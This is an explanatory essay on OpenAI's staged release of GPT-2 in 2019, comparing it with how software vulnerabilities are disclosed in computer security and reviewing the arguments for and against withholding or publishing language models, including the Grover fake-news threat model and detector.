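# GPT-2, responsible disclosure, and whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

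## GPT-2's release and how software flaws are disclosed

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which word comes next. The AI laboratory OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but kept the full model back, out of concern that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, an older name for the practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing.

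OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure", borrowed from computer security, started an argument that has outlasted GPT-2. Some people took the comparison with security as a reason for AI researchers to delay publication, while others used it to argue for publishing promptly. A third group thought AI researchers should stop borrowing from security altogether. They were all arguing about whether publishing research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would guard against that misuse. Understanding their arguments requires knowing what OpenAI released and when, and what security researchers do when they find a flaw.

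### GPT-2 and its four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a text from all the words before it. The training text came to 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI used only those linked to by users of the forum site Reddit, where the link had a score of at least three from other users. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, also called model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Much of the later dispute concerns these weights, because anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, had less than a tenth as many parameters and was trained on less than a tenth as much text.

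A user gives GPT-2 an opening and the model continues it. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI got a reasonable result in about half of its attempts. On technical or obscure subjects the model could do badly. Its typical faults included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water. It also beat earlier systems on several standard language tests without any training for those tests. On one of them, LAMBADA, it reached 63% accuracy, against 59% for the previous record and more than 95% for people. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. It used Amazon reviews, and the fine-tuned model could write product reviews with a chosen star rating. OpenAI later said this was one of the demonstrations it considered when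 deciding what to release.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2, and the sampling code, which makes a trained model produce text. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. Readers could therefore learn how GPT-2 worked and experiment with the small version, but to get the full model they would have had to assemble a similar dataset, write the training code and pay for the computing. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers were able to do this. It expected its decision to limit how many organisations did so at first, and it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

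By May 2019 OpenAI had named its approach "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The family had four models.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Parameters as restated | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a first analysis of how to detect GPT-2's writing |
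| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | Technical report, a template agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | Code, a detector for GPT-2's writing |

The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI used the lower figures in its February and May posts and had switched to the higher ones by August, so accounts of GPT-2 give different sizes depending on which post they drew on. The August date is that of OpenAI's six-month follow-up post, *GPT-2* (2019). The November date comes from a news report published the same day, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

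Alongside its public releases, OpenAI began privately sharing the two largest models in May with partners in AI and security research. By August it had named four: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface to generate text from the larger models, or did both. They studied how convincing the text was, how extremists might use it, what biases it carried and how well software could detect it.

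Other laboratories published larger language models between August and November. OpenAI still went ahead with its last stage because, it explained, it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The whole process took nearly nine months. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues also rejected "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on secrecy about how a system works to keep it safe, as a reason to withhold the model any longer. They wrote that it was "not a valid release strategy" for GPT-2 because OpenAI had already described the model and released a small version, and a motivated group could rebuild the rest.

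### The quarrel over publishing software flaws

Security researchers had been arguing about publication for decades by then. Their argument uses three terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use; in software it is usually a mistake in the code. An exploit is code, or a method, that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. The international standard on vulnerability disclosure (ISO, 2020) defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any behaviour of a product or service that violates a security policy, even an unwritten one, so configuration mistakes and poor design choices can also count.

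Someone who finds a vulnerability in another company's product can report it privately to the vendor, the organisation responsible for the repair, and tell no one else until a patch is out. Vendors have tended to favour this approach, and in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris wrote that most vendors understood "responsible disclosure" to mean this. The opposite approach is full disclosure, which means publishing the vulnerability to everyone at once, without telling the vendor privately first. Its advocates want the publicity to force vendors to issue updates faster.

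Vendors and finders each had a reasonable complaint about the other. Microsoft objected that most customers can protect themselves only by installing an update, so publishing a flaw before the update exists leaves them exposed. Matt Thomlinson, in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), added that in the company's experience attacks become significantly more likely once the details are public. Finders complained that vendors failed to act on their reports. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly says that where no responsible channel for disclosure exists, researchers often feel that they can get a vendor to act only by going public.

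In October 2000, CERT/CC told readers of Bugtraq, a public security mailing list, that it would disclose every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The policy took effect on 9 October (CERT/CC, 2000). The trade press noticed that this was a compromise. Route Fifty (2000) described the policy as fuller disclosure, though not total, and Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits when it published vulnerabilities. The policy gave vendors time to work on a fix in private, and it assured the people who reported flaws that these would be made public even if the vendor did not respond.

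The term "responsible disclosure" was itself disputed, because it implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible for vendors to take so long to produce one. In July 2010 Microsoft announced that it would use the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead. Moussouris credited the idea to others in the field, including Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who had called the old word "too loaded". She also pointed out that the drafters of the international standard had already dropped "responsible" from its title. According to *Responsible Disclosure Is Wrong* (Caudill, 2015), even the person who coined the older term had come to prefer "coordinated".

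When Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated disclosure", it also began allowing the finder and vendor to warn the public together before a patch was ready if attackers were already using the vulnerability. Otherwise, the company presented the new practice as the old one with a better name. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* largely agrees, but it distinguishes the two by how the timetable is set. Under responsible disclosure, the finder announces a timetable and the vendor has to adapt to it, while under coordinated disclosure the two negotiate. In Microsoft's account of responsible disclosure, however, the finder waits until the vendor is done. The term had therefore referred to at least two arrangements, with the vendor controlling the timing in one and the finder in the other. OpenAI adopted the term in 2019, nine years after Microsoft had dropped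 it.

### One vulnerability, from report to repair

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, keeps a public list of its recent reports called *Reporting Transparency*. One entry concerns a vulnerability in macOS Frameworks, part of the Mac operating system. Project Zero reported it to Apple on 30 October 2026, and Apple's deadline is ninety days later, on 28 January 2027.

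Someone first discovers the flaw, normally without leaving a public trace, and reports it privately to the vendor. The report begins an embargo, the agreed period during which the vulnerability stays private. The vendor uses this time to check the report, find the cause, and write and test a patch. Testing can take longer than an outsider would expect. Moussouris explained that checking whether a patch closes a simple flaw is quick, but the vendor also has to make sure the patch does not break other software, and at Microsoft's scale a 1% failure rate could affect millions of customers.

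Some information about a flaw can be shared during an embargo. Before 2025, outsiders would not have known at this stage that a report like the macOS one existed. In July of that year, Willis (2025) announced a trial under which Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report. It keeps the technical details and any code that demonstrates the flaw private. CERT/CC may share the details of cases it handles with other vendors, outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure during an embargo, if it trusts them and they can help with the solution or are themselves at risk.

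The embargo is meant to end when the vendor releases a patch. The vendor normally issues an advisory with the patch, listing the affected products and how to fix them. Most advisories include an identifier from the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each vulnerability so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

The full details are published separately, on a date that depends on whether and when the vendor releases a patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that releases a patch within 90 days gets a further 30 days before the team publishes. If Apple released its patch on day 47, which is 16 December 2026, Project Zero would publish the details on 15 January 2027. If Apple released it on day 83, 21 January, they would come out on 20 February. With no patch at all, Project Zero would publish on 28 January. A vendor that patches close to the deadline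 therefore keeps the details private for longer than one that never patches, which gives even a slow vendor a reason to finish its patch in time.

Google has enforced its 90-day deadline against large companies before. Early in 2015, its team published vulnerabilities in Apple and Microsoft products that the two companies had not fixed in time. The disclosures were controversial. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), Google then stopped counting deadlines that fell on weekends and public holidays, and added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. The grace period is still in the current policy, and for the macOS report it would run to 11 February 2027.

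Users have to take the last step, because a patch protects a computer only once someone has installed it. Willis uses the common term "patch gap" for the delay between a patch's release and its installation. He also describes an earlier delay that outsiders tend to miss, which occurs because many products contain parts from other companies. When a chip maker repairs the software that runs its chip, each manufacturer that uses the chip still has to build the repair into its own update before customers can install it. Project Zero began announcing its reports early mainly so that these manufacturers would know a repair was on its way.

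If the vendor never replies, the finder can publish after giving notice or ask CERT/CC to step in. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to reach the vendor itself and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, whether or not the vendor responds.

### The deadlines in force

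CERT/CC's limit is still 45 days, as it was in 2000. The centre thinks this is already hard for a large organisation to meet and sees little to gain from a shorter limit. But the limit is a default. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if there is evidence that attackers are using a vulnerability, and it will publish later if fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It also reserves the right not to publish at all.

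Project Zero gives vendors twice as long and has adjusted its rule several times. In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch appeared, so users had plenty of time to install an early patch but only a day to install one released on day 89. Willis (2021) introduced the present arrangement, which adds 30 days for users to install the patch. If Project Zero finds that attackers are already using a vulnerability against real users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90, with a possible three-day grace period. The 30 days for installation still apply if the vendor meets the shorter deadline.

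The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, is less specific. It is written for vendors and covers how they should receive reports, what an advisory should contain and how to coordinate when several companies have the same flaw. A disclosure timeline is an optional part of a vendor's policy, so a company can follow the standard without committing to a set number of days. Its drafters thought no fixed process could suit every case, given the volume of reports and how incomplete the information often is. ISO published the standard in October 2018, confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision (ISO, 2018).

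### The offense-defense balance

These policies all rest on a guess about whether attackers or defenders gain more when a flaw becomes public. The general term for this is the offense-defense balance, which comes from international relations. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis used the relative ease of attack and defense to help explain when states have reason to fear one another. Scholars have since applied the idea to particular weapons. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extended it to knowledge, where the balance is how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders.

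## OpenAI's case for staged release as responsible disclosure

OpenAI used the phrase "responsible disclosure" once in its February 2019 announcement and did not define it. The thinking behind it went back at least a year. Much of the reasoning that the announcement left out is in a 2018 report about how people might misuse AI. Three of the announcement's seven signatories, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also worked on that report.

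### Where the comparison came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford. One of its four main recommendations was that AI researchers should import best practices, where they apply, from fields with longer experience of research that can do both good and harm, such as computer security. The workshop participants were confident about importing red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The report listed responsible disclosure among a longer set of practices worth investigating.

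They discussed disclosure for two separate problems. One was flaws in AI systems, such as one that lets someone trick an image classifier into mislabeling an image. These flaws are closely comparable to software flaws because the system has a maker who can receive a private report. But they left several questions open, including whom the finder should notify, how much notice to give, and what would count as a patch for an AI system.

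The other problem was research that works as intended but could help people cause harm. The authors asked whether researchers should delay or withhold such findings, and pointed to computer security as a precedent. GPT-2 raised this second problem, because OpenAI was worried that the model wrote well enough to deceive people, not that it contained a mistake that needed repair.

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues described openness as a matter of degree. A researcher can publish a vague description of an achievement, an outline of the algorithm, or the source code and trained model with tutorials. The less the researcher shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result, which hinders misuse but also slows legitimate work. Security researchers already limit what they share, often publishing a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible,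 rather than a fully working exploit. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of AI software that imitates a particular person's voice, which might be too risky to publish in full because criminals could use it for automated, personally targeted scams.

The paper also described hypothetical institutions that would hold back a risky result until safety measures existed, while still crediting the researchers for being first. Another option was to share a risky capability only with organisations that met certain conditions, such as good security routines, and to publish it if this group concluded that wider release would do no harm. OpenAI's later arrangements with its GPT-2 partners resembled this second option.

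The report cautioned against companies using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really served their commercial interests, and called for anyone who borrowed a practice such as responsible disclosure to explain their reasons publicly. It also said that secrecy was unlikely to stop everyone, because well-funded attackers could obtain code through espionage, but that it had a better chance of reducing the risk from less capable attackers.

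### From "responsible disclosure" to "staged release"

In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and a technical paper instead of the full model, and called this responsible disclosure. It explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It cited biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long debates about responsible publication, and admitted that it was not sure its decision was right. It promised to revisit the strategy in six months but did not commit to releasing the larger models.

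In May, OpenAI added two practices that strengthened the comparison with responsible disclosure. It used staged release to give people time to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and see what happened after each stage. It also gave the larger models to outside researchers who were working to prepare society for them, a practice it called partnership-based sharing.

Before releasing its second GPT-2 model in May, OpenAI considered how easily different people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human effort this took, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It thought the second model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something comparable. Withholding it would therefore have done little to hinder anyone who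 wanted to misuse it.

By then OpenAI had stopped using the security term "responsible disclosure". In May it wrote of ways to "responsibly publish" GPT-2, and its August and November posts refer to "responsible publication". Critics of the comparison in February were responding to OpenAI's decision to withhold a model, and OpenAI had not yet announced a release schedule.

### The argument for waiting

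The argument starts from the fact that attackers need less time than defenders. Someone who wants to fill a website with fake comments can start using a text generator the day it comes out, but the people who run websites or study disinformation may need months to understand it and prepare. The day after the announcement, a post by the AI education group fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), summarised OpenAI's claim as being that a larger model might cause significant harm before the wider community had time to consider it.

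By publishing a paper and a small model, OpenAI warned the people who would have to deal with machine-written text without giving everyone else the best means of producing it. The small model served much the same purpose as a security researcher's proof of concept. Waiting also kept more options open, because OpenAI could release a withheld model later but could not recall one that people had already downloaded. When nobody knows how large a risk is, that is a good reason to start with the smaller release and watch how people use it.

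The delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't stop every attacker. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three groups by skill and resources: people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or merely curious; people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool; and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They concluded that staged release would mainly affect the first two groups. A delay would matter less to a government because it could train its own model like GPT-2, while a spammer would probably have to wait for someone to publish one.

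OpenAI also wanted to set an example by offering GPT-2 as a case study, because it expected that AI researchers would eventually have to decide how to publish risky work. OpenAI had predicted in its charter, published nearly a year earlier, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

Delaying a model's release stops protecting people once another laboratory publishes an equivalent model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how quickly. Afterwards, OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far attempts to reproduce GPT-2 had got. Someone who finds a software flaw has a similar problem, because they usually cannot tell whether an attacker has already found it.

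The argument also puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. Brundage, who has since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history on AI safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought a new OpenAI statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence that they posed an immediate danger. OpenAI had no such evidence when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

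### The comparison, element by element

In its announcement, OpenAI did not explicitly match the parts of GPT-2's release to the parts of software disclosure. The table shows the most natural interpretation.

| Element | In software | With GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | A researcher, often from outside the company that made the product | OpenAI, which had also built the model |
| Flaw | Usually a mistake in the code of a particular product | The difficulty that readers and websites have in telling machine-written text from human writing |
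| Exploit | Code or a method that turns the flaw into a working attack | The weights of the larger models |
| Vendor | The organisation responsible for the repair | Nobody in particular; websites, readers and lawmakers could each do something |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw | Nothing that removes it; detection software, checks on how accounts behave, public scepticism and new laws could reduce the harm |
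| Embargo | 45 or 90 days by default, with the technical details private | 264 days for the largest model, with its design public from the first day |
| Publication | Full technical details, normally after a patch | The weights of each model in turn, smallest first |

OpenAI had more control over GPT-2 than a researcher normally has over a security flaw they report. It had built the model it was worried about and at first held the only copy, so an attacker without access to that copy had to train a similar model or find someone who had. A researcher who reports a flaw in macOS did not create it, and an attacker can discover it independently on any computer that runs the affected version.

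The weights are closer to an exploit than to a vulnerability, because they would let an attacker take advantage of people's trust in written text. On this reading, OpenAI did roughly what CERT/CC had done in 2000, when it began publishing vulnerabilities on a deadline but still withheld exploits. This version of the comparison suits OpenAI best because it explains why the company could describe GPT-2 in a technical paper on the first day, when a normal embargo would have kept such details private.

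OpenAI withheld the largest model for 264 days, almost three times Project Zero's deadline for disclosing software flaws and nearly six times CERT/CC's. It chose the length of the delay itself, since there was no vendor to negotiate with. In May it published about 250,000 text samples for each combination of model and settings, so that outside researchers could study the larger models' writing without having the models.

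The comparison is weakest on the vendor and the patch. Apple can release an update that repairs a flaw in macOS on every computer that installs it, but no update can stop people from believing a fluent fake news story. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. Software that detects machine-written text could help, but OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate to rely on alone and acknowledged that publishing it would also help people evade it.

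### Partners and warnings

OpenAI came closest to security practice when it shared the larger models with partners. Just as CERT/CC may share details with trusted outsiders during an embargo, OpenAI gave the models to selected researchers who could study misuse and detection. According to the summary that Solaiman and colleagues published, the partnership agreement limited each partner to research uses that OpenAI had approved and prohibited them from passing the model to anyone else. Partners had to update OpenAI on their work every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. They also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited".

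A partner that wanted to publish its findings had to send OpenAI the manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It then needed OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Embargoes in software normally end in publication. Under Project Zero's rules, for example, a vendor cannot stop the team from publishing once the deadline has passed. The summary of the GPT-2 agreement, however, gives no date on which a refusal would lapse and no outside body to which a partner could appeal. In this respect the agreement resembled the vendors' understanding of responsible disclosure, in which the researcher waits until the company is ready.

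OpenAI's partners could study the problem but could not fix it. The people best placed to act on their findings ran social networks, email services and other websites. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI had talked with some potential defenders, including companies that disinformation campaigns might target and activists who worked on online abuse. OpenAI also discussed GPT-2 in Congress. These conversations warned some people, but they were not a procedure for notifying whoever was responsible for a repair.

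The partnerships would also have been hard to expand. Each one took extensive negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard approach to sharing models would work. They suggested that a future system might vet participants once and then give them several models on the same terms. Adding partners would mean more people looking for problems, but also a greater chance that someone would leak the model or hackers would steal it.

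Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that if OpenAI found people misusing GPT-2, it would have to alert the "affected stakeholders" and work out a plan with them, and that the discovery would affect the timing of its releases. This is the closest equivalent in OpenAI's plans to telling the vendor. But they thought that AI researchers, security professionals, policymakers and the people affected would still have to settle the rules for such notices together. They did not specify who would count as affected or how soon OpenAI would contact those people.

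Evidence of attacks would also have had the opposite effect on timing. Project Zero publishes sooner when attackers are already using a vulnerability, since secrecy then mostly hurts users. In August, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of its 774-million-parameter model might change its plan to release the largest one, which presumably meant delaying it. Both policies are reasonable, because anyone misusing the 774-million-parameter model did not yet have the largest one, so OpenAI still had something worth withholding.

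### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, criticized the comparison in the same month that OpenAI made it. Peter Eckersley, who co-wrote the 2018 report, was at EFF when he worked on it. In *OpenAI's Recent Announcement* (2019), EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but argued that OpenAI had handled the release badly and had used a security term to justify something quite different.

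EFF pointed out that responsible disclosure always aims to make the knowledge public within a reasonable time, and that OpenAI had given no date or plan for doing so. That was true in February. OpenAI largely answered the criticism by announcing its stages in May and releasing the full model in November, but it never committed to a date. Even in August, it planned to release the largest model "in a few months" unless something changed its mind. Project Zero, by contrast, tells vendors which day it will publish if no patch appears.

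OpenAI never found an answer to EFF's objection that there was no vendor it could approach to solve the problem of believable fake news. EFF wrote that the weakness was in society as a whole, so society had to know about the danger and develop ways to detect or manage it. OpenAI partly agreed. Its announcement had warned that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and Solaiman and colleagues later gave the public's need for time to adapt as one reason for staging the release.

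OpenAI and EFF disagreed about whether society could prepare without the model. EFF thought OpenAI was preventing independent researchers from studying the risks it had raised. It complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had given everyone else only a list of possible harms instead of a rigorous assessment. It asked OpenAI to give at least academic researchers access to the full model. OpenAI partly addressed these objections with its partnerships, its published samples and the longer analysis it released in August, but access for four institutions was still far less than EFF had requested.

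EFF's most ambitious claim was that no amount of waiting would reduce the risk. It expected the danger to grow as powerful institutions reproduced the model while the public still didn't know how it worked. In software, waiting helps because the vendor uses the time to write a patch, but nobody was writing one for GPT-2. EFF was also right that others would reproduce the model, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so.

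Even so, EFF overstated its case. A delay can reduce harm without a patch if it keeps a model away from less skilled people while others learn to recognise the text it generates. When OpenAI posted its update in August, six months after the announcement, nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, so people who could not train one still did not have one. How much harm the delay prevented depends on what those people would have done with the model and how much defenders achieved in the meantime.

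EFF also doubted that any single organisation could judge the social effects of its own work objectively, and it worried that OpenAI's example would encourage other private laboratories to publish less. It wanted outside researchers and policy experts to take part in such decisions beforehand. OpenAI consulted more widely only after the announcement. In March it held a discussion on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, of which it was a member, and in June the two began a longer project on the subject. Eckersley, who had by then become the Partnership's director of research, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the staged release had been "a useful experiment", and that the debate had revealed many subtle questions about when and how to publish risky research.

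### Zelikman's defence of withholding

Some people thought OpenAI should not release the full model at all. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, argued this in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to an article that had asked OpenAI to release the model. He was mainly concerned about astroturfing, the creation of a false appearance of popular support. His example was fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality rules in the United States, which were easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same format. Writing more varied comments by hand is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied ones at little cost. It made mistakes in longer texts, but Zelikman did not find this reassuring, because fake news had never needed to be consistent to spread.

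Zelikman also saw a problem with each way the internet might adapt. Websites could require people to prove who they were, but this would end anonymity, and only about 0.1% of Twitter users had verified accounts at the time. If websites verified people but let them hide their names, some would sell their accounts. People could choose to listen only to those they already trusted, but this would create echo chambers and could not work on an open forum. Longer posts might be harder to fake, but only until the models improved. His examples support EFF's view that nobody could repair the weakness.

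He conceded that someone would probably put an equivalent of GPT-2 online within a few months anyway, and that the companies and governments with the most to gain from such a model could easily pay for their own. But he thought withholding GPT-2 would give lawmakers some opportunity to respond. He suggested that in the meantime OpenAI could give the model to some non-profit institutions, under contracts that set out specific research objectives. The partnerships OpenAI announced in May are close to this proposal.

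Zelikman would have supported delaying release by a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and AI researchers would deal with the implications in that time, but he did not. He also thought that a promise to release the model once better laws were in place would sound like a threat. He and EFF agreed that a fixed delay would not make release any safer. EFF therefore wanted OpenAI to open the model to researchers, while Zelikman wanted OpenAI to keep it from the general public.

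His prediction that a copy would appear within months undermines his hope for legislation, because lawmakers would have had very little time to act. His better argument was that researchers could use a model of limited danger to practice deciding what to publish, before they had to make the same decision about something worse. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher whom Zelikman quoted, defended the decision on similar grounds, calling it an experiment in "responsible release", although he regretted that tinkerers could not yet build applications and companies with GPT-2. Such an experiment can be useful even without a vendor to notify or a patch to wait for, so this part of the case for withholding GPT-2 does not depend on the comparison with software flaws.

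## The security case for publishing at once

Other AI researchers drew the opposite lesson from computer security, where researchers publish flaws so that defenders can study them. These AI researchers thought defenders needed access to text generators for the same reason. While OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, three teams published models of about the same size and defended their decisions partly on security grounds.

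Jeremy Howard of fast.ai had already set out much of their argument in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, although he did not fully accept it. In security, a zero-day attack uses a vulnerability that the vendor has had no time to fix. Howard compared releasing a powerful model without warning to this, and he was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI.

Howard thought security practice favoured OpenAI on this point. He expected other organisations to need at least a couple of months to reproduce GPT-2, which would give people some time to discuss what to do. But he also thought the hardest part of developing a technology is usually showing that it can work, which OpenAI had already done.

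### The cost of a copy

Howard could not find a figure for the cost of training GPT-2, so he estimated one. GPT had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them from Amazon would cost about $50,000, which he doubled to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Alternatively, someone could buy eight processors and a computer to hold them for about $20,000 and train the model in ten months.

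At these prices, withholding the model would do little to stop the serious misuse Howard thought most likely, which was a foreign power expanding its disinformation campaigns. A foreign power could easily spend $100,000. Many small organisations could not, so they would be unable to learn what the model could do or use it to identify and answer disinformation. Howard expected a large community to build better defences, and cited Wikipedia and open-source software as examples of what large groups can build. Even so, he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave people with fewer defences.

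Two teams later reported what their own models cost. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a fake news generator whose largest version matched the full GPT-2 in size, and put its cost at $10,000 for the data and $25,000 for the training. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained a copy of GPT-2 and published it between OpenAI's August and November releases. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) valued the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000.

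The Brown team described OpenAI's delay as a "security strategy" that depended on models like GPT-2 being difficult to reproduce. Gokaslan and Cohen had reproduced one with no earlier experience with language models, so they argued that many other people could too. They also cited Grover as evidence that large language models were the best defense against text from similar models, and concluded that releasing theirs was a reasonable first step against future abuse.

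Gokaslan and Cohen's copy is weaker evidence than it seems, because they built on what others had already published. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings, started from a public program for collecting web pages, and used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. GPT-2 was therefore easier to copy by late August than it had been in February. They made it easier still by releasing OpenWebText, their reconstruction of the training data. Four years later, people were downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

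People who can copy a model may decide not to publish the copy. Solaiman and colleagues mention Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, who intended to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay. He told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that software researchers often wait only around one month before publishing a vulnerability, while OpenAI had held GPT-2 back for several. The standard deadlines are somewhat longer than a month, though still far shorter than OpenAI's delay. But they exist to give vendors time to write a patch, and GPT-2 had no vendor. One could argue that OpenAI therefore had no reason to wait, or that it should have waited longer than a software researcher would because society adapts more slowly than a vendor.

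### Grover as a threat model

Zellers and colleagues made the most detailed case for release. They used threat modelling, a computer security practice of studying a system from an attacker's point of view to find its weaknesses and possible defences. They believed that people still wrote most online disinformation, and wanted to understand machine-written disinformation before it became common.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes the problem as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants to produce fake stories that will spread widely or persuade people. The stories must also seem real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier, which could be a social network, tries to tell real stories from fake ones. It has unlimited real news to learn from but few examples of any particular adversary's work, because it normally gets them only by blocking an account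 or website.

The team built Grover to simulate an adversary. GPT-2 continues the text a user provides, which makes it hard to steer. Grover treats an article as five connected parts (website, date, authors, headline and body) and can generate a missing part from the others. An adversary could enter a newspaper's web address and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", use Grover to write the article, and then use it to invent an author and improve the headline. The team paid raters to score articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale. Propaganda written by people averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, the raters preferred articles written by people.

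The team also turned Grover into a detector, which identified Grover's own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives. They suggested that this was related to how generators choose words. A generator that picks freely from all possible words gradually drifts away from normal human writing, so people often restrict it to the most probable words, such as those that together account for 96% of the probability at each step.

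Human writers sometimes choose words from the other 4%. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling within the generator's permitted range, the chance that all *n* words of a text do so is 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for 100 words and practically zero for a full article. A detector can therefore look for a lack of unlikely words, but it has to identify the words to which the generator would have assigned low probability. Another copy of Grover is well suited to this, so the team thought that defenders needed the model itself.

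Zellers gave further reasons in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). Neither Grover nor GPT-2 could yet match human journalists over several paragraphs, and an adversary would need a lot of human labour to keep the output on message. Zellers therefore thought the existing models could not do significant damage. A serious adversary would have enough money to train a larger model anyway, so researchers needed to start on defences immediately. Zellers considered giving researchers access to Grover through an interface that hid the weights, but expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hamper research.

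These reasons partly conflict. If serious adversaries train their own larger models, detectors built from Grover will have to recognise text from models that defenders have never seen. Zellers and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when the generator was larger than the detector. But Zellers also reported that Grover could recognise news articles written by GPT-2 without having trained on any, which suggests that part of what a detector learns applies to other models.

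### Access to the largest Grover

In practice, the Grover team released its work in stages. They made the code and the smaller models public in mid-2019, but researchers had to apply for the largest model, and the team checked each applicant's information. More than 30 research teams obtained it this way, whereas OpenAI had named four partners. On 17 September the team let anyone download the model without applying, as they announced on the project's code page, *Grover*.

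The Grover team decided to share its largest model with researchers partly in response to OpenAI's staged release. Like EFF, Zellers complained that journalists had tried OpenAI's most capable model while researchers had at first received only a weaker one. Solaiman and colleagues described the Grover team's incremental approach as similar in its caution to OpenAI's.

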